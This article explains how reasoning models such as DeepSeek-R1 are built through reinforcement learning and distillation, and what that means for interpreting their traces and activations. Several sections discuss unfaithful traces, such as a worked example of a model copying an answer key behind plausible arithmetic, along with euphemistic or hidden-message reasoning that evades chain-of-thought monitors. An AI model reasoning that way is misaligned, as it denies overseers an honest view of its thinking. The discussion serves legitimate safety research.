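# How training with search and distillation affects the interpretability of reasoning models

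## How search and distillation make a reasoning model, and what can be inspected

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long stretch of intermediate text, usually called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers. On a hard mathematics problem, it may write thousands of words of calculation and switch from one approach to another before giving an answer. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, and published the model's weights and an account of its training.

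Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Two methods turn it into a reasoning model. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the reasoning traces that ended in a correct answer more likely. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger teacher, mostly its reasoning traces. Many models are trained with both.

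Interpretability research studies how a network arrives at its output. In a reasoning model, researchers can inspect both the written trace and the numbers the network computes while producing it. Training could easily make one easier to interpret and the other harder, so a claim that reasoning models are "more interpretable" means little unless we know which one was measured and how.

### Four things called search

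The word "search" causes a lot of confusion in this area, because people use it for at least four different things.

One is tree search that produces training data. The best-known version is Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaZero used to master board games. Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, describe how it carries over to language. A program keeps a tree of partial solutions, where each node holds the problem and the first few reasoning steps. The program walks down to the edge of the tree, samples about five possible next steps, picks one, lets the model write on to the end and checks the final answer. It then updates two counts for every node on the path: the number of visits, N, and the number of wins, w. On later walks it prefers nodes with a high value of

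w / N + α √( ln N(parent) / N )

The first term favours steps that have worked, the second favours steps that the program has rarely tried, and α sets the balance between them. The finished tree shows which steps led to success, and the model trains on this information. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds such a tree during reinforcement learning. It uses pieces of 256 tokens and limits each path to 16,384 tokens, so a path can be about 64 pieces long. In all these methods, a program outside the model does the searching.

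Some models are trained on symbolic search written out as text, as in Stream of Search. Researchers run a classical algorithm on a puzzle, write down every step, including dead ends, as one long string, and train a model on the strings. Because the algorithm has exact rules, a program can check each line the model later writes.

Reinforcement learning is also a search, but a looser one. Training samples many complete traces for each problem and strengthens whatever worked, without building a tree or scoring partial solutions. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert describes this as letting models "lightly search over behavior space".

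A model can also backtrack within a single trace, writing out an attempt, then "wait", then a different attempt. This text looks like a search, but we can't determine from the text alone whether the network internally does anything resembling a search while producing it.

### Whether o1 used tree search

Before DeepSeek published its method, outsiders had to guess how o1 worked, and many guessed that it used tree search. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" but gave few other details. Outsiders also drew on rumours about an internal project named Q*. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, published on Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert supposed that Q* had found valuable traces through some form of tree search over reasoning steps. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, treated search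 as the way to implement the model's thinking.

Rush and Ritter weighed four candidates: sampling traces and training on the good ones, rewarding individual steps, AlphaZero-style search, and training on mistakes followed by corrections. The arguments they listed for AlphaZero-style search were its record in games and its ability to use more computation during training. The arguments against it were the resources needed to keep many partial solutions open, the algorithm's complexity, and comments and rumours from OpenAI.

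By the end of 2024 Lambert had changed his mind, and in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* he argued that all of o1's "search" could happen within ordinary reinforcement learning. OpenAI had shown a chart on which accuracy rose with the computation spent per answer, and many readers took this as a sign that OpenAI could control the amount of search. Lambert pointed out that sampling many ordinary answers and sorting them by length could produce the same curve. Tülu 3, a project Lambert worked on, provided another hint. When the team ran outcome-only training for longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases such as "wait, let me check that" several times in a trace. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that Nat McAleese of OpenAI later described the o-series models as still "just" language models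 trained with reinforcement learning.

The best evidence came from DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 was trained without tree search and, according to the report, solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) on a single attempt, against 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek had tried Monte Carlo tree search and given up on it. Text has vastly more possible continuations than chess has moves, so the team capped the number of branches, but this left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The team also could not train a good enough model to judge partial solutions.

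None of this proves what OpenAI did, but it does show that o1's performance is not evidence of a hidden tree search. The kind of search therefore matters when reading interpretability results, because findings about a network trained on tree search over chess moves may not hold for a language model trained by sampling whole traces.

### The DeepSeek-R1 pipeline

DeepSeek's models are the natural shared example, because their weights are public and the report describes each stage of training.

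The first model, R1-Zero, was trained from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base using reinforcement learning alone. At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each. Simple rules gave one reward for a correct answer and another for placing the reasoning between the required markers. After 10,400 steps, the model's score on AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, then became much more frequent after step 8,000.

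DeepSeek did not give R1-Zero any worked examples to imitate, but its base model had seen some in pretraining, where the data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI models. As a control, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before o1. After training, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. So the method works without leaked reasoning traces, although this result provides little evidence of how much the leaked text shaped R1-Zero's style.

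R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, and some mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this, in four stages:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's traces on thousands of problems and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more to match, and people checked the results. The base model then trained on them by imitation.
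2. **Reinforcement learning.** The rules were the same as for R1-Zero, plus a reward for the share of words in the target language. This extra reward cost a little performance.
3. **Imitation at scale.** DeepSeek sampled new traces from the stage-two model, kept the correct ones, and threw out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 reasoning samples remained. The team added some 200,000 others, on tasks such as writing and translation, and trained on the whole set.
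4. **Reinforcement learning again.** Learned reward models now also scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

In the last stage of R1's training, the helpfulness model scored only the final summary, but the harmlessness model scored the reasoning trace as well. R1's reasoning was therefore graded, although the model is often described as one whose reasoning was not. That description is roughly true of R1-Zero, apart from the grading of format.

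The cold start matters even more for anyone who reads the traces. R1 tends to write "I", while R1-Zero more often used "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek chose the first-person voice because users like it, but *DeepSeek-R1* warns that it may invite unwarranted trust, since the vivid style will "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". R1's traces sound human partly because of the annotators' work.

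Finally, DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller students. It trained existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 samples by imitation only.

| Model | Last stage of training | AIME 2024, single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% |
| R1, after stage 1 | Imitation of rewritten traces | 59.0% |
| R1, after stage 2 | Reinforcement learning | 74.0% |
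| R1, after stage 3 | Imitation of 800,000 samples | 78.1% |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning with added reward models | 79.8% |
| Qwen 32B student | Imitation of 800,000 samples | 72.6% |
| Qwen 32B without a teacher | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 47.0% |

Distillation became so popular because, for the same Qwen base model, copying R1 worked far better than over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning (bottom two rows). The students are convenient for interpretability research because they are small and public. But they never went through outcome-based reinforcement learning on R1's problems, so a researcher who compares one of them with its Qwen or Llama original is measuring the effect of imitation.

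Distillation recipes have changed since R1, so findings about R1's students may not hold for newer models. Lambert notes in *The Rise of Reasoning Models* that the smaller Qwen 3 models first imitate a teacher's outputs and then learn to match the teacher's token probabilities on text they write themselves. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash learns in a similar way from several specialist teachers.

### What the two objectives reward

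Both methods come down to a short formula. Write x for the problem, s₁, s₂, … for the tokens of a teacher's trace and answer, and p for the probability that the model assigns. Imitation makes this loss as small as possible:

L = − Σₜ log p( sₜ | x, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ )

Outcome-based reinforcement learning makes this average as large as possible, where the model writes its own trace and ends with an answer y:

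J = average of R(y), with R(y) = 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise

The imitation loss rewards the student for predicting the teacher's next token, even when that token is part of a mistake. It doesn't measure whether the student would reach the right answer by itself, or whether the student's internal computation resembles the teacher's. So a student could learn to write "let me double-check" at the right moments without checking anything.

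The outcome reward has a different limitation, which is that it scores only the answer and not the reasoning before it. DeepSeek's algorithm takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average reward for all attempts at the same question, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so training reinforces a mistake in the middle of a correct trace as much as the rest of the trace. Over many samples, training will tend to favour steps that help over steps that don't, but this pressure is indirect, and it favours steps that are useful to the model whether or not a person can follow them.

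Another term in the objective penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model, which could in principle keep the writing close to ordinary language. But DeepSeek replaced that copy every 400 steps, so the penalty only loosely limited drift over the course of training.

DeepSeek also tried scoring individual reasoning steps. Its report lists three obstacles: it is hard to define what counts as a step, it is hard to tell whether a given step is right, and the model can exploit a learned judge of steps.

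### Text and activations

The trace is easier to inspect. Anyone who has it can read it, count phrases in it, give it to another model, or edit it to see whether the answer changes.

The other object to inspect is the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. A large model produces thousands of them per layer and token, and a single one rarely means anything by itself. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations. Each direction is a pattern across many of the numbers that represents some property of the input or the computation. One feature might be active in passages about prime numbers, and another just before the model abandons an approach.

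A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns a dictionary of features and represents the activations at each token as a sum of a few of them. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages where it is most active. The label is a guess and can be wrong. For example, a feature labelled "doubt" may respond only to the word "wait".

Researchers can check a feature by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model is writing and observing what changes. If a supposed backtracking feature is real, adding more of it should produce more backtracking. A positive result shows that the direction can cause the behaviour, though it may not be the usual cause. To compare two models, such as a base model and the reasoning model made from it, researchers use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both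 at once. It shows which features the two models share and which belong mostly to one.

The network computes each token of the trace from its activations, and that token then becomes input for everything that follows, so the trace is part of the computation. But a lot of computation happens between tokens that never appears in the text. Some experimental models also carry intermediate reasoning steps in activations instead of written text, which researchers call latent reasoning.

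### Four properties of a trace

Researchers also ask different questions about the text itself, and a trace can do well on one and fail another. Lambert illustrates the outcome reward with a small problem: find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The answer is 77. Suppose that the prompt also contains, by accident, an answer key with the number 77 on it, and that a model writes this:

> The primes below 20 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The first four add up to 17. Adding 11 and 13 gives 43. Adding 17 and 19 gives 77. So the answer is 77.

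The outcome reward is 1, and the trace is highly legible. Legibility means how well a given reader, human or model, can follow and use a trace. Almost any reader can do so here, but in other traces a strong model may easily follow shorthand that a person can't.

A trace is valid if every step is correct under the rules of the procedure it supposedly follows. This trace has two errors, which cancel. Adding 11 and 13 to 17 gives 41, and adding 17 and 19 to 43 would give 79.

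A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. If the model took 77 from the answer key, the trace is unfaithful because it presents the number as the result of a sum. Proving this requires an intervention rather than closer reading. For instance, a researcher could change the key to 78 and run the model again to see whether the answer follows. Faithfulness is also separate from validity. If the trace said 41 instead of 43, every step would be correct, but the trace would be just as unfaithful. And if a model did work out its sums on the page, but mistakenly wrote 43 and so reached 79, its trace would be invalid but might well be faithful.

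Monitorability is how reliably someone can detect a stated property of the model's behaviour from its traces. It is measured as a success rate over many traces, so a single trace can't establish it. Suppose the property is that the model copied its answer from the key. If copied answers often come with sums that don't add up, a monitor that checks arithmetic could catch much of the copying, even if the key is never mentioned in the traces. Training that corrected the arithmetic without reducing the copying would make the traces more valid but the copying harder to monitor.

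## The arguments that interpretability becomes easier or harder

People began arguing about how this kind of training affects interpretability soon after o1 came out, when outsiders could read only the few raw traces OpenAI had published. They argued mostly from how the training works. Some of the arguments concern the model's text and others its activations, so two arguments can reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

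### More of the work moves into readable text

Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, made the simplest case for optimism in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (January 2025). Kidd observed that OpenAI's models were improving mainly because they wrote longer and better traces. If a model does more of its thinking in text that people can read, and less in its activations, people can supervise more of that thinking. Kidd concluded that oversight through the trace would probably become more useful, as long as developers didn't switch to reasoning in activations.

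A longer trace doesn't reduce the computation that happens in activations, because the network still runs a full forward pass for every token it writes. The argument makes more sense as a comparison with a larger model that computes its answer in one pass and shows no intermediate steps.

The other premise is that the text reflects the model's thinking. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) disputes this, arguing that written rationales can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a model. Kidd had already acknowledged that traces are not always faithful, but he expected that developers could make them more faithful. He also hoped that testers using language models would catch most attempts to hide messages in a trace.

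Kidd also expected, at first, that reinforcement learning on traces would amount to "process-based supervision", where the developer judges how the model reasons as well as what it answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in the comments that much of this training rewards outcomes. An outcome reward doesn't score the steps, so it can't supervise how the model reasons. Kidd then added a note to the post saying that he no longer thought reinforcement learning on traces was straightforwardly the same as process-based supervision, and that more reinforcement learning on traces would be bad news for safety.

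Kokotajlo also thought that mixing the two kinds of reward was worse than rewarding outcomes alone, because a model trained to make its trace look nice may learn euphemisms that carry the same information without alarming anyone. Another commenter argued that an outcome reward should push towards faithfulness, because it encourages the model to use its earlier text to get the answer right. But it should also push against legibility, because the model may discover strategies that its readers don't know to look for.

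However, the push towards faithfulness exists only where the model needs its trace to reach its answer. The model that copied 77 from an answer key didn't need its sums, so the reward didn't reinforce using them.

### Long computations have to pass through text

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. The top layer's results reach the bottom layer only when the model picks a token and reads it as input for the next one. If a computation needs more consecutive steps than the stack allows, the model has to spread it over several tokens and pass the intermediate results through the text.

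Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this idea in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of steps that a model can carry out without passing through something a person can interpret.

To count steps, they break the network into operations on at most two numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. Operations that don't depend on each other's results run at the same time and count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because you can add two pairs at once and then add the subtotals. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

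The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- **First hidden layer:** multiply the input by a weight (1 step) and apply the ReLU (1). That makes 2.
- **Second hidden layer:** multiply four inputs by their weights (1), add the results (2) and apply the ReLU (1). That makes 4.
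- **Output:** multiply four inputs by their weights (1) and add the results (2). That makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If someone runs this network ten times and feeds each output back in as the next input, the whole computation is 90 steps deep. The opaque depth is still 9 if every output appears as text that a person can read, but it is 90 if the outputs stay hidden.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give this approximation:

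opaque serial depth ≈ L × ( 4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17 )

L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers the model passes from layer to layer for each token), S is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean "round up". For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the two logarithms are 13 and 17, so each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps and the whole model has a depth of 5,160. Doubling the width adds only 240 steps. With a trace of 10,000 tokens, the model can do up to 51.6 million steps in a row, but it has to go through a written token at least once every 5,160 steps.

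Depth also grows slowly as models get bigger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand that the smallest of four models in Google's open Gemma 3 family has a depth of at most 4,490 steps, and that the largest, with 27 times as many parameters, has a depth of at most 11,662. Sheffield and colleagues found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000 steps. The two papers allow different basic operations, so their counts aren't comparable.

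So far the argument is only that the model must write something. To conclude that people can follow its reasoning on hard tasks, we also have to assume that hard tasks need long chains of steps. Complexity theory offers some support for this assumption. Under widely believed conjectures, a computer can solve some problems in reasonable time that no shallow network can solve, including one standard form of planning. But these results describe what happens as problems grow without limit. They don't show which real tasks need more than 5,160 steps, and much of the thinking we'd like to know about might need no more than that.

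We also have to assume that the text is readable, and the measure doesn't capture how training affects readability. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately defined depth so that reinforcement learning and distillation leave it unchanged, even if they make the trace illegible. This lets a developer work out the depth before training starts, but two models with the same architecture get the same score even if one writes plain English and the other writes gibberish.

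A model's measured opaque depth can vary greatly depending on what is judged interpretable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text and revises it over many passes. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Engels and colleagues put its opaque depth at up to 608,016 steps if nobody can interpret the states between passes, 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. If those states are interpretable, the depth drops to 23,571 steps, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's figure.

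Even when a model needs a readable trace to solve a task, the trace can leave out factors that influence its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes a difficult medical diagnosis task that models could not do without a trace. The patient's sex strongly influenced the diagnoses, but the traces almost never mentioned it. A bias can affect a judgement in very few steps, so the depth argument does not imply that the trace will mention it.

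Finally, developers could change the architecture. Latent reasoning, which bypasses the written tokens, would make all 51.6 million steps in the example opaque. Running the same layers several times has a milder effect. Sheffield and colleagues point out that 60 layers run twice can be about as deep as 120 layers run once. In 2026, people raised concerns about the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this still leaves room for a two- or threefold increase in depth over OpenAI's previous models.

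### A smaller model has fewer parts, but may pack them more tightly

Kidd also considered how longer reasoning might affect research on activations. If a model can make up for being small by thinking longer, a reasoning model should have fewer parameters than an equally capable model that answers quickly, so researchers who try to label a network's parts would have fewer to label.

But the larger model in this comparison may never exist. Reinforcement learning doesn't remove parameters, and R1 is as large as its base model. The argument works only if the developer would otherwise have built something bigger. Outsiders often can't tell whether that is true, and commenters under Kidd's post disagreed even about whether o3 was a bigger model than o1.

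Kidd raised the main objection himself. A smaller model of equal ability may contain about as many features as the larger one, with less room for them. Networks can hold more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Suppose three features are arrows in a plane, 120° apart. If only the second feature is active, at strength 1, measuring the activations along the first arrow gives cos 120° = −0.5, although the first feature is absent. With only two features, the arrows could be at right angles and the reading would be 0. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate overlapping features, but this gets harder as the overlap increases.

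Kidd thought that this crowding might hinder interpretability more than the number of parameters does, but he left the overall effect open. The objection also assumes that two models with the same score have the same number of features, which is uncertain. A small model that writes down its intermediate results may not need features for everything that a large model computes internally, but it may need extra ones to keep track of its own trace.

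### Rewarding answers could produce a private language

The alignment researcher Abram Demski argued in *o1 is a bad idea* that OpenAI's method takes us further away from interpretability. He starts with an ordinary model, such as GPT-4, asked to reason step by step. Nobody has trained it to write text that prompts itself into better answers, so it processes its own reasoning much as it would text written by someone else. If the reasoning improves the answer, it probably does so because of what the words mean. Demski calls this a very weak kind of interpretability, but he values it.

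Outcome-based training weakens that inference, because it rewards any text that leads to better answers. The text may help because its reasoning is better, or through "subtle styles of self-prompting", which affect the model for reasons that have little to do with what the words mean to us. Demski argues that the model could in principle learn a new internal language. He quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that you can tell reinforcement learning is working properly when models stop thinking in English.

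Demski also worries about traces that look like normal English but contain patterns that only the model responds to. These are harder to notice than traces full of strange words. He compares them to adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways that fool a classifier. Rewarding the model for readable traces wouldn't solve this, because a judge who can't see the pattern will reward traces that contain it. Demski would prefer to have another model paraphrase the trace, and to penalise the reasoning model if its answer depends on the exact wording. This works only if the paraphraser changes the wording enough to disrupt the pattern.

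The usual reply is that pretraining keeps the trace close to human language. One commenter under Demski's post pointed out that a model relies heavily on its pretraining when it backtracks and must choose what to try next, so it can't easily discard its native understanding of language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this influence a "natural language prior". They think reasoning training has so far shaped traces less than pretraining has, but that this may change if developers greatly scale up reasoning training. Korbak and colleagues raise the same concern in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), and cite older experiments in which models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English.

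Reinforcement learning is very unlikely to make a model jump to a private code, because it can only reinforce text that the model writes. R1-Zero wrote 512 traces at each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in total. If a useful private code had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in any given trace, we'd expect it to appear about 0.005 times in the whole run. But a model could move to such a code gradually, since every oddity that the reward reinforces makes similar oddities more likely. DeepSeek's penalty on drift was too loose to rule this out.

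It's also unclear whether the model would gain anything from a private language. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that the odd text in o3's traces, where the same word may appear twice in a row for no apparent reason, is less efficient than English. If so, cost pressure and better training should both remove it. 1a3orn treats drift as a separate threat, in which the wording changes because the reward doesn't constrain it, and the change neither helps nor hurts the model. A commenter under Kidd's post compares odd passages in traces to the pointless twitching of game-playing agents, which persists because it hardly affects the score.

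Paraphrasing could help tell these possibilities apart. If the strange passages are filler, replacing them with plain English shouldn't lower accuracy. If accuracy falls, the original wording was helping the model reach correct answers. That wouldn't prove that the model had found a better code, since ordinary words may have taken on new meanings that the paraphraser didn't know.

Even a useful new language might be readable. One of Demski's commenters expected notation invented for mathematics to stay intelligible, because automatic checking of the results would tie it to something real. Another replied that Shinichi Mochizuki's supposed proof of the abc conjecture is very hard to understand, even though it is written in something like mathematical English.

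The evidence in the anchoring debate is also hard to interpret. According to 1a3orn, a new model that trains on an older model's traces will probably inherit their style, so its writing may reflect those traces more than its own reinforcement learning. Developers may also have corrected the traces without disclosing it. A participant in the same discussion complained that believers in drift could count every illegible trace as support and attribute every legible one to hidden corrections. A fair test needs a model whose training is fully known and whose traces nobody has edited or rewarded for style. R1 doesn't meet these conditions because its cold-start examples were rewritten, but R1-Zero comes closer.

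### Kokotajlo's four levels

In a comment on Demski's post, Kokotajlo ranked the designs that developers might choose:

1. Pretrained models with a little training on human feedback, which get much of their power from the software built around them.
2. Models trained to write long traces, with techniques such as a paraphraser to keep the traces faithful.
3. Models trained to write long traces without such techniques, so that the trace evolves into a highly optimised jargon.
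4. Models that pass activations back to themselves and no longer have to go through tokens at all.

Kokotajlo predicted that safety would fall from level 1 to level 4 while capability rose, and that companies would therefore keep moving down the list. He thought a faithful trace lets developers notice when training has given a model the wrong goals, so that they can try again, but he didn't think it makes the model safe.

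For a given network, opaque serial depth is the same at levels 1, 2 and 3 and rises sharply only at level 4. It therefore can't distinguish level 2 from level 3, and Demski's argument is about the move between those two. The ranking also assumes that jargon develops unless someone prevents it, which people who trust the anchor deny. One commenter doubted that companies could easily reach level 4, or the far end of level 3, even if they wanted to, because they would first have to solve a problem of keeping the training under control.

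### The record of the search may disappear

The pseudonymous writer gwern argued in a comment on Kidd's post that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for the next model. When o1 finds the right answer, the developer can cut the dead ends out of the trace and train a successor on the clean version. The successor has "a more refined intuition" and needs less search. The precedent is the AlphaGo and AlphaZero family of game-playing programs, whose networks learned from the results of search until they could play at roughly professional level without searching.

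gwern was writing about how companies would spend their computing power, but the idea has an awkward consequence for interpretability. Suppose a model tries seven approaches to a problem before the eighth one works. Someone who reads its trace can see what the model rejected, and often why. The successor goes straight to the eighth approach. Its trace is shorter and probably easier to follow, but the reasons for ignoring the other seven are now somewhere in its weights, and a researcher would have to look for them in the activations. The developer may still have the old traces, but they record a different model's search.

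For this to happen on a large scale, developers must put much of their computation into producing training data. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* leaves open whether the extra computation will go mainly into answering users or into training. The method also needs a way to recognise success. In mathematics and programming a program can often check the answer, but commenters under Kidd's post doubted that this would work nearly as well elsewhere. One also questioned whether cleaned traces are useful training data, and suggested that students fail to learn from reasoning that has been reordered or cut down to its successful part.

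Serial depth is another limit. Training on clean traces doesn't add layers, so the successor can't repeat a million-step search while computing a single token. It can learn shortcuts for spotting a promising approach, but where no shortcut exists, it will have to write out the search again. DeepSeek's filtering of R1's training traces is at most a partial example of what gwern describes, since a correct and tidy trace can still contain many false starts.

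Distillation can also pass on habits that a student wouldn't have developed by itself. Sheffield and colleagues worry that a shallow student might learn skills from a teacher with much greater opaque depth, such as hiding messages in a trace, that it could never have learned alone while people were monitoring its outputs. The student's own depth score wouldn't reveal this, so the researchers want developers to disclose when they use such teachers.

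### What each argument predicts

Most of these predictions need a comparison in which something else stays fixed, such as ability, architecture or the difficulty of the task.

| Argument | Object | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the work moves into text (easier) | Text | Readers can explain a reasoning model's answers from its trace better than they can explain those of an equally able model that answers at once | Changing the steps in the trace rarely changes the answer, or important influences are missing from the text |
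| Long computations must pass through text (easier) | Text | On tasks that need more steps than one token allows, accuracy collapses without the trace, and models struggle to hide the steps | Models solve such tasks with the trace removed, or hide the steps from a monitor without losing accuracy |
| Smaller models have fewer parts (easier) | Activations | At equal ability, the same effort explains more of the smaller model's behaviour | The smaller model takes as much effort or more |
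| Smaller models pack features more densely (harder) | Activations | At equal ability, features overlap more in the smaller model, and sparse autoencoders separate them less cleanly | Overlap is no greater in the smaller model |
| Outcome rewards produce a private language (harder) | Text | With more training and no pressure on style, traces become less legible, and paraphrasing them lowers accuracy | Traces stay legible after long training of this kind, and paraphrasing costs nothing |
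| Wording drifts because nothing holds it in place (harder) | Text | Traces become less legible, with no gain in accuracy or efficiency | The wording stays stable without any correction, or the strange wording outperforms plain English of the same length |
| Clean traces replace the record of the search (harder) | Text and activations | Each generation writes fewer failed attempts on the same problems, and more of the choice between approaches happens in the activations | Students learn poorly from cleaned traces, or still have to write out the search |

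## What has been found inside game-playing networks trained by search

Chess programs are the clearest case of search distilled into a network. The rules are exact, the training method is public, and researchers have spent years studying the inside of the trained networks. All of this work concerns activations, because these networks don't write reasoning traces.

### How AlphaZero distils its own search

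AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and returns a probability for each legal move, called the policy, and an estimate of how the game will end, called the value. It starts with random weights and never sees a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained such a network for a million steps, using this loop:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows one line of play, favouring moves that the policy rates as likely or that lead to positions with a good value. The network evaluates the new position at the end of the line, so the program doesn't have to play on to checkmate.
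2. The program counts how many simulations tried each available move. Early in the game it picks a move at random, with the more visited moves more likely, and later it always plays the most visited one.
3. It stores positions from the game, together with the visit counts and the final result.
4. The network trains on samples from the last million stored positions. It learns to predict each move's share of the visits and the result of the game.
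5. After every 1,000 training steps, the newer network takes over the self-play. The search now has a better guide, so it produces better targets, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose that the policy slightly favours move A, but the simulations reveal that A loses the queen three moves later. The numbers might look like this:

| Move | Policy before training | Visits out of 800 | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
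| A | 50% | 80 | 10% |
| B | 30% | 680 | 85% |
| C | 20% | 40 | 5% |

Training reduces the loss −Σ π(m) log p(m), where π(m) is move m's share of the visits and p(m) is its probability under the policy. Here the loss starts at 1.17 and would reach its minimum of 0.52 if the policy matched the visits exactly. Models distilled from R1 minimise the same kind of loss when they are trained on its traces, but AlphaZero's training targets come from the network being trained, combined with search.

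R1's students are also trained on every step of the teacher's trace, whereas AlphaZero's training target contains only the conclusion of the search. The target includes the 10% for move A, but not the line of play that loses the queen. To predict that 10%, the network has to recognise the problem in a single forward pass, either from patterns in the position or by working out some of the consequences. gwern's argument about training a successor on cleaned-up traces uses this loop as its precedent, so what the network learns from the loop matters to that argument.

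### Human concepts in AlphaZero's activations

McGrath and colleagues investigated whether a network that had learned only from its own games contained anything a chess player would recognise. They used probes, small models trained to predict a stated property from another network's activations. If a simple probe can predict king safety from a layer's activations, that layer contains information about king safety in an accessible form.

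The researchers took some of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for king safety, mobility, threats and so on. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as forks and pins. They computed each concept for positions from human games and trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and stage of training. They scored the probes for numerical concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average.

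The probes predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75 after ten of the network's twenty blocks, from 64,000 training steps onwards. Very early in training, they could hardly predict it. Many other concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, when the network's opening play was also changing quickly, and a second training run gave similar results. One probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and its accuracy rose from layer to layer. So the network was taking at least one of the opponent's possible moves into account without running a search.

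A good probe score doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, or even that it has quite the same concept. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe overestimated Stockfish's evaluation in White's favor, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search will play the exchange out, but AlphaZero's network has more reason to include it.

Low probe scores are also hard to interpret. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters, probe accuracy on human concepts fell from as much as 85% in the early layers to between 50% and 65% in the deeper ones, and describes this as a drift towards alien representations. McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar drop for threats and material in AlphaZero, but thought the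 network might have used the information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probes can't show which explanation is right, because they only test for concepts that someone has already defined.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that chess players didn't already have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that scored higher along the chosen line. Among such directions, they preferred those that used few activations.

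This produces many candidates, so the researchers kept only concepts that were teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if another AI agent learned from examples of it, and novel if it captured something present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This is slow, but it is the only way to keep the advantage. The researchers roughly describe the concept as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and they warn that any short label would oversimplify it.

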